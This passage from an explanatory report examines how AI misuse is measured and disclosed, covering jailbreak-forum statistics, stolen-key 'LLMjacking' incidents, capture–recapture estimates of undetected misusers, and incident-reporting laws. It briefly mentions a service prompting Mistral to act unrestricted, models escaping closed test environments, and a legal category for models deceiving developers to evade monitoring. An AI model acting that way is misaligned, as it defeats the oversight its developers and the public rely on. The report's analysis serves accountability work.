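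Forum posts measure how much people talk about misuse rather than how much of it occurs. Talk about jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) grew by roughly three quarters. More people may have been succeeding, or more may have been asking for help because the old methods had stopped working. One seller claimed that an autonomous hacking tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

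Leaked records show that advertising can badly misrepresent the product. Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a service that promised an unrestricted hacking AI. The AI was Mistral, an ordinary open model, with instructions to act as if it had no limits, and the advertised automatic scanning did not exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, only about 200 had paid.

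Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes an academic study of 163 discussion threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. ChatGPT appeared in 52.5% of the threads that mentioned legal AI products, DeepSeek in 27.9% and Claude in 19.7%. ChatGPT also has far more users than Claude, so these percentages don't rank the services by how much misuse they host. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist and co-author, proposes tracking the share of criminal products that claim to use AI, but concedes that "advertising does not mean adoption".

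Counts of this kind can also change sharply from month to month. The security company Flashpoint recorded about 362,000 discussions of AI in November 2025 and about 6 million in December, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026). Criminal use of AI is very unlikely to have grown sixteenfold in a month. It is more plausible that Flashpoint changed which channels it collected, or that a few channels were full of automated posts.

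Flashpoint's 2025 total of more than 1.5 billion discussions doesn't fit these figures either, since twelve months at the December peak would make only 72 million. One of the numbers is wrong, or they count different things.

### What investigators find after a break-in

Investigators who work for a victim can examine the incident itself as well as people's claims about it. On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published a report on "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen access to run AI models at a victim's expense. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million*, Mandiant responded to several such incidents in 2026 in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in one day.

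Google found that one group often breaks in while another resells the access. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. The developer's records would show only the corporate customer whose keys were stolen, not the thief or the service's subscribers.

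This is stronger evidence than forum talk because the bills show that someone used the models. They don't show what for, and some subscribers may only have written ordinary software.

The bills are also weak evidence about the typical case, because Mandiant's cases come from organisations that called in outside help, and a company that lost $500 would probably just replace the key. "Several" incidents is too vague to give a rate, and the articles on the report give no total. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few cases at the start of the year and that a real ecosystem was now emerging. Growing awareness of LLMjacking could explain some of that change.

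Other researchers have counted stolen access instead of incidents. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish article, reports that the security company Check Point followed an operation that collected nearly 3,000 working keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports thousands of login sessions that still worked in data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. These figures show how much access thieves hold, but not how often anyone uses it to seek harmful help.

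Google found that the average advertised price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, while the number of sellers also grew. More sellers would normally push prices down, so demand probably grew faster than supply. But the average may also have risen because sellers started to offer more valuable accounts. Collier says that business accounts sell for far more than private ones.

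Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe, including Bitsight, Flashpoint, Okta, Acronis, Check Point, Positive Technologies and Google, which also develops Gemini. These companies have a commercial reason to stress growth in those threats, though not all of their conclusions are alarming. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), also from a security vendor, concludes that most AI-enabled activity added to existing methods without replacing them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that people on these forums still had to ask one another for help with basic setup.

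### Why victims can't easily count AI-assisted attacks

The most useful outside figure would be the share of all attacks in which the attacker used AI. Victims can rarely tell whether the attacker did, because they see the fraudulent email or the stolen files but not the prompts behind them. LLMjacking, in which attackers use stolen credentials to run AI models on a victim's account, is an exception because the AI use appears on the victim's bill.

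Neither Mandiant's cases nor the Positive Technologies and ITMO study gives this share. The study reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, and models acted autonomously or almost autonomously in five of them. Those five include legal searches for security flaws and tests in which models escaped from a closed environment, so not all of them were criminal attacks. The study also covers only cases that someone noticed and wrote up. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches draws on Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, so that part isn't independent of Anthropic's own detection.

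### Estimating what two sources both miss

Outside evidence can add cases to the developer's list. If the developer and an outside source search for the same actors independently, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many actors both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose a developer's internal detection finds 200 actors in a year and tips from partners find 50. Of these, 20 are on both lists. Internal detection therefore found 20 of the partners' 50 actors, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all actors, the 200 it found are 40% of the total, and the total is 500. The general formula is:

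estimated total = found by the first source × found by the second ÷ found by both

The estimated total here is 200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500 actors. The two sources together found 230 different actors (200 + 50 − 20), which leaves an estimated 270 that neither found. The estimate is imprecise because only 20 actors appear in both sources. Chance alone would allow a total between about 370 and 720.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an actor's chance of being on the other. Developers and their partners often break this assumption by sharing information. If the developer tells a partner about an actor and the partner then reports that actor back, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If partners report only actors the developer hasn't already announced, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

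Within each source, every actor must also have the same chance of being found. They almost certainly don't, because careless actors are easier for every source to find. Suppose there are really 500 actors, half careless and half careful.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Found internally | 175 (70%) | 25 (10%) | 200 |
| Found by partners | 45 (18%) | 5 (2%) | 50 |
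| Expected on both lists | 31.5 | 0.5 | 32 |

The two sources still find 200 and 50 actors, but 32 are now on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 310 instead of 500. By that estimate, the sources missed about 95 actors, but they actually missed 282. Careful actors are rarely on either list, and the large overlap among careless ones makes detection look better than it is.

Actors whom neither source could find don't affect the estimate. If another 10,000 people were misusing open-weight models on private machines, all three numbers in the formula would stay the same. The estimate can only describe actors whom both sources had some chance of finding over the same period.

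Finally, the developer has to match the two lists correctly. The estimate would rise from 500 to 667 if it failed to recognise five of the 20 shared actors, and fall to 400 if it wrongly matched five others. Such mistakes are likely when one source knows an actor by a group name and the other by an account, especially if the account was stolen or belongs to a reseller.

No developer appears to have published the overlap needed for this calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic mention tips in individual cases, such as WhatsApp's lead on the Cambodian scam network, but their threat reports don't give the number of actors found by each route and by both. Case reports can't supply the overlap, because it consists of tips about accounts that the developer has already banned, and such tips would rarely lead to a new case.

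Outside firms find cases that could go into such a calculation. Check Point's report includes one from Gambit Security, in which an affiliate of the ransomware service The Gentlemen used Claude Code to attack at least six organisations. This case would count as found by both Anthropic and an outside firm if Anthropic had already found the user independently, and otherwise only as an outside find.

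### Where inside and outside evidence agree

Both kinds of evidence indicate that people who misuse AI often use several models. Nimmo and colleagues reported this from OpenAI's cases, and Acronis, working independently of any AI developer, found that its operator used more than 10 models. In the academic forum study, the shares of threads that mention ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok add up to 118%, so some threads must discuss more than one. Using several models makes displacement more plausible, because someone who already does so can easily move work between them.

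They also agree that attackers are using AI agents more. Anthropic says that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report. In the forums Bitsight studied, mentions of agents and two related topics rose by 67%. Google describes a case in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. However, SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google sees an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

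The sources agree much less on how common this is. Anthropic reports it in "most" of its published operations, and the Russian study found it in five of 55 documented cases. But Anthropic chose notable operations and counted any in which AI carried out or coordinated the work, while the Russian study counted only autonomous or nearly autonomous action. Neither share can be applied to attacks in general.

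Other figures can't be compared at all because they use different units. Anthropic counts banned accounts, Bitsight counts mentions, Mandiant describes incidents and bills, and Check Point counts keys. The almost eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 45% growth in discussion of AI on the forums Bitsight tracks.

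## What developers must disclose and what would make their figures comparable

Developers use different units partly because there is no common rule for counting misuse. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. But none of these laws requires a developer to report a misuse attempt just because it detected and blocked one, however dangerous the request was. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because a separate US law requires online services to report it once they know about it.

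### When a developer must report an incident

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

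- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

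A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

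A blocked request does not meet this definition. The only event that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer. A user who lies about the purpose of their work, as the operators of GTG-1002 did, does not trigger the duty.

Much successful misuse also falls outside the definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed and injured fewer than 50 people. The law's list of weapons leaves out conventional ones, so the guided weapons that Claude users were developing in Yemen would not count.

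Under SB 53, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so if a user seems to be planning a shooting, the developer uses its own threshold to decide whether to call the police.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a critical safety incident in the same way and give developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report one. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

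The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident". Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A code of practice on the same site sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
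|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2029, and redacted audit reports |
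| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code does not require companies to publish incident reports |

In the three states, individual incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, but the yearly summaries go to the legislature and the governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. It has a column for a link to each report, so anyone will probably be able to read the summary.

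That summary could list no incidents even if people had misused models, because developers could have blocked thousands of requests for help with weapons and had nothing to report. Adding the three states' summaries together could also count the same incident three times, because a developer covered by all three laws has to report it in each state.

### Near misses in the European code

The European code applies to much smaller incidents than the state laws. Companies that sign it must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15. They must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model was involved, even indirectly. GTG-20006's email thefts could plausibly qualify as cybersecurity breaches.

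Some blocked attempts also fit the code's definition of a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. But the code calls for near-miss data only in the report on an actual serious incident, and only if the developer can reasonably assume the two are connected.

Suppose a developer blocks all 500 attempts to attack hospitals. This part of the code doesn't require it to report these near misses, because no serious incident occurred. If attempt 501 succeeds and seriously disrupts a hospital, the developer has to report the incident and any related pattern it found among the earlier attempts. It can report that pattern as a total, without describing each attempt. The AI Office would therefore learn about near misses mainly when safeguards had failed.

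Another European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does lead to public enforcement figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) links to the company's DSA reports, which cover only part of Claude.ai.

### Audits and misleading statements

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and issued the required reports about new models. The law does not require the auditor to check how many accounts the developer banned or how much misuse its detectors miss.

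An audit could still cover misuse figures indirectly, because developers have to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to measure the sensitivity of a biological classifier every six months, the auditor would need to check that it had done so. Without such a promise, the auditor would have much less reason to look.

All three state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that invented a detection rate for requests about biological weapons could break this rule. The rule is weaker against figures that are correct but easy to misread, such as a classifier's score on a test set, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also doesn't require developers to publish a detection rate.

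### Voluntary sharing and outside checks

When developers share information about blocked attempts, they usually do so voluntarily, as tips to other companies or findings for governments. This information helps the recipients stop particular people, but it doesn't show how common misuse is, because developers choose what to share.

Another company's action sometimes partly confirms a developer's finding. OpenAI found a group of suspicious accounts on X that had all quoted the same post, and X appears to have suspended them without relying on OpenAI's assessment. The suspensions support the conclusion that the accounts were fake, but not OpenAI's description of what ChatGPT contributed.

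In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit outside evaluators. Whether this improves misuse figures depends on what the evaluators are allowed to examine. An evaluator who only tests new models could find weaknesses in the safeguards but could not tell whether a ban total was correct. To check the total, the evaluator would need access to the enforcement records and would have to review random samples of bans and of conversations that no detector had flagged.

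The outside testers, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, examined safeguards, not published counts of misuse. Anthropic's page of ban totals and OpenAI's June 2026 report mention no outside check of their findings, so readers have to take those findings largely on trust. Companies can allow more scrutiny, as Google did when it paid for an outside assessment of YouTube's method.

### What a readable report needs

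A reader needs nine pieces of information to interpret a misuse figure:

- **Unit:** whether the figure counts requests, accounts, people or operations.
- **Denominator:** the total number of that unit in the same period.
- **Period:** when the activity took place and when the developer acted.
- **Coverage:** the share of use that the developer could inspect.
- **Source of cases:** how many came from classifiers, investigators and outside tips.
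- **Changes:** new detectors, policies or definitions since the last report.
- **Review rule:** the evidence that reviewers needed before they acted, and the rule the user had broken.
- **Error rates:** how much misuse the system misses and how often it flags innocent use, with the method of measurement.
- **Choice of cases:** how the developer selected the ones it describes.

In a hypothetical report that combines these disclosures, a developer bans 1,200 of its 40 million active accounts in six months for seeking help with biological weapons, or 30 per million. The developer can inspect 70% of accounts and estimates that it catches and bans 80% to 90% of the misuse among them. A recheck of a random sample of bans suggests that 3% were mistaken.

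About 1,164 of the bans were therefore correct, and the number of accounts seeking such help was probably between 1,850 and 2,080. This assumes that misuse is as common among the accounts the developer can't inspect as among those it can. If it were twice as common there, the range would be about 2,400 to 2,700. Readers who disagree with the assumption could see how much it affects the estimate.

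The report should also make the figure comparable with the previous one. Suppose the developer banned 850 accounts in the previous six months and has since introduced a better classifier. Bans have risen 41%, to 1,200. If the developer runs the old classifier on the new traffic and finds it would have led to 900 bans, the like-for-like increase is only 6%. Publishing both counts for the new period once, whenever a detector changes, would prevent much of the confusion.

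The table applies the list to three publications. The ban totals are those for July to December 2025.

| | Anthropic's case report, September 2026 | Anthropic's ban totals | OpenAI's report, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Partly: cases, with account numbers for some | Yes: accounts | Partly: two clusters, without account numbers |
| Denominator | Not for its 30-day biology search | No | No |
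| Period | Yes: December 2025 to August 2026 | Yes | No |
| Coverage | Partly: mentions zero data retention in individual cases | No | No |
| Source of cases | Partly: stated for some cases | In general terms only | No |
| Changes | In general terms only | No | No |
| Review rule | Partly: defines "disrupted" | Partly: names the policies but not the evidence needed | Partly: explains the evidence for each cluster |
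| Error rates | Partly: a refusal rate for one user | Partly: appeals and overturned bans | No |
| Choice of cases | Yes: the most notable and novel | Not needed, because the total includes every ban | Partly: explains why the two campaigns matter |

Anthropic's ban total for the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's October 2026 report leave similar gaps. The table omits Google's tracker because it is not mainly a record of enforcement.

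A case report that only describes what a few people did can omit most of these items. OpenAI's June report, for example, makes no claim about how common influence operations are on ChatGPT, so it hardly needs a denominator. These omissions matter when a developer uses its cases to support a general claim, as Anthropic did about attackers' skill.

### Would fuller disclosure help attackers?

Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret. One group in OpenAI's June report had analysed Facebook's systems at length, partly to reduce the risk that Facebook would notice the group's accounts were coordinated. Groups like this would also study published detection rates. A developer that reported a rate of 95% for one type of weapon and 40% for another would show attackers where its safeguards are weakest.

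But this argument applies to only a few of the nine items. Knowing how many accounts a service has or when a reporting period ended doesn't help anyone evade a classifier. Coverage is more sensitive because it shows how much traffic is not inspected. Still, customers with zero data retention already know they have it, and the researchers on the chikungunya platform had already found partners who offered it.

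Developers could publish a sensitivity range for the whole system, without separate rates for each topic. Even a fairly wide range would help. In the earlier example of 1,800 bans, the number of attempts could be between about 3,300 and 37,500. If the developer stated that sensitivity was between 20% and 30%, and nothing else changed, the estimate would narrow to between about 6,700 and 18,800 attempts.

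A developer could also wait to publish a classifier's error rates until it has replaced the classifier, when attackers would gain less from them. Some risk would remain, because the new classifier may share weaknesses with the old one. The figures would also be less useful by then, particularly if users had moved to a different model. Case reports already involve similar delays. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes activity that the company had disrupted up to nine months earlier.

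### Privacy and innocent users

Totals reveal little about individual conversations unless the numbers are very small. If a developer reported two bans at virology institutes in a named country, colleagues might guess who the banned researchers were. The developer could instead write "fewer than ten" and leave out the country.

Measuring error rates is more intrusive, because the developer has to examine conversations that no detector flagged. Automated labelling only partly reduces the intrusion, since someone still has to check some of the labels by hand. Case studies can reveal even more about users. In June, for example, OpenAI described internal work reports that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. Publishing such details is easier to justify when the users are running a covert propaganda campaign than when the user is a scientist whose purpose is unclear.

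A total's label can also harm innocent people. If Anthropic listed the venom and toxin researchers, whom it banned under its regional rules, as "biological weapons: 2 accounts", readers would infer much more than the company knows. Reporting the broken rule and the suspected danger separately would avoid this and keep the biology total from rising whenever regional enforcement becomes stricter.

### The developer that looks hardest

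Careful developers can also be worse off under fuller disclosure. Suppose people make 1,000 misuse attempts on each of two services. One developer catches 80% of them and reports 800, while the other catches 20% and reports 200. A newspaper that compared only the counts would conclude that the first service had four times as much misuse. If bad publicity or lawsuits followed, the first developer could reduce its count by looking for misuse less carefully.

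Publishing sensitivity along with the counts would correct the comparison, since 800 ÷ 0.8 and 200 ÷ 0.2 both give 1,000. But a developer that looks less carefully may not know its own sensitivity. To make the counts comparable, a law would have to require developers to measure the misuse they miss as well as publish a count.

The European Commission has tried to reduce the fear of reporting by saying that a company does not admit wrongdoing when it reports a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, journalists and people suing the company could still use a high reported number against it.

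Confidential audits would let a developer prove its claims without publishing all the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's audit rules offer a model, although they don't cover misuse counts. Under these rules, developers may require auditors to work on site and may restrict their notes, but must give them the materials they reasonably need. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Under similar rules, an auditor could confirm that a ban total was correct and that sensitivity fell within the published range, without revealing how the classifier works.

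The auditor would still need to sample conversations at random, including ones the developer had not flagged. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor and can redact the public version of the report, so readers would have to trust both of them to some extent.

Common definitions would make developers' figures easier to compare. The Commission published a standard form for serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A similar form for bans could require every developer to count accounts in the same way and to separate spam, regional violations and attempts to cause harm. Ban rates could still differ between services because they attract different users.

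Developers can disclose more before a standard form exists. Anthropic already divides its child-safety reports by detection method, so it could probably do the same for at least some bans. Neither that breakdown nor the total number of active accounts would help attackers much in avoiding detection. Competitors might learn something from the number of accounts, but that is a commercial reason for secrecy and has little to do with safety.
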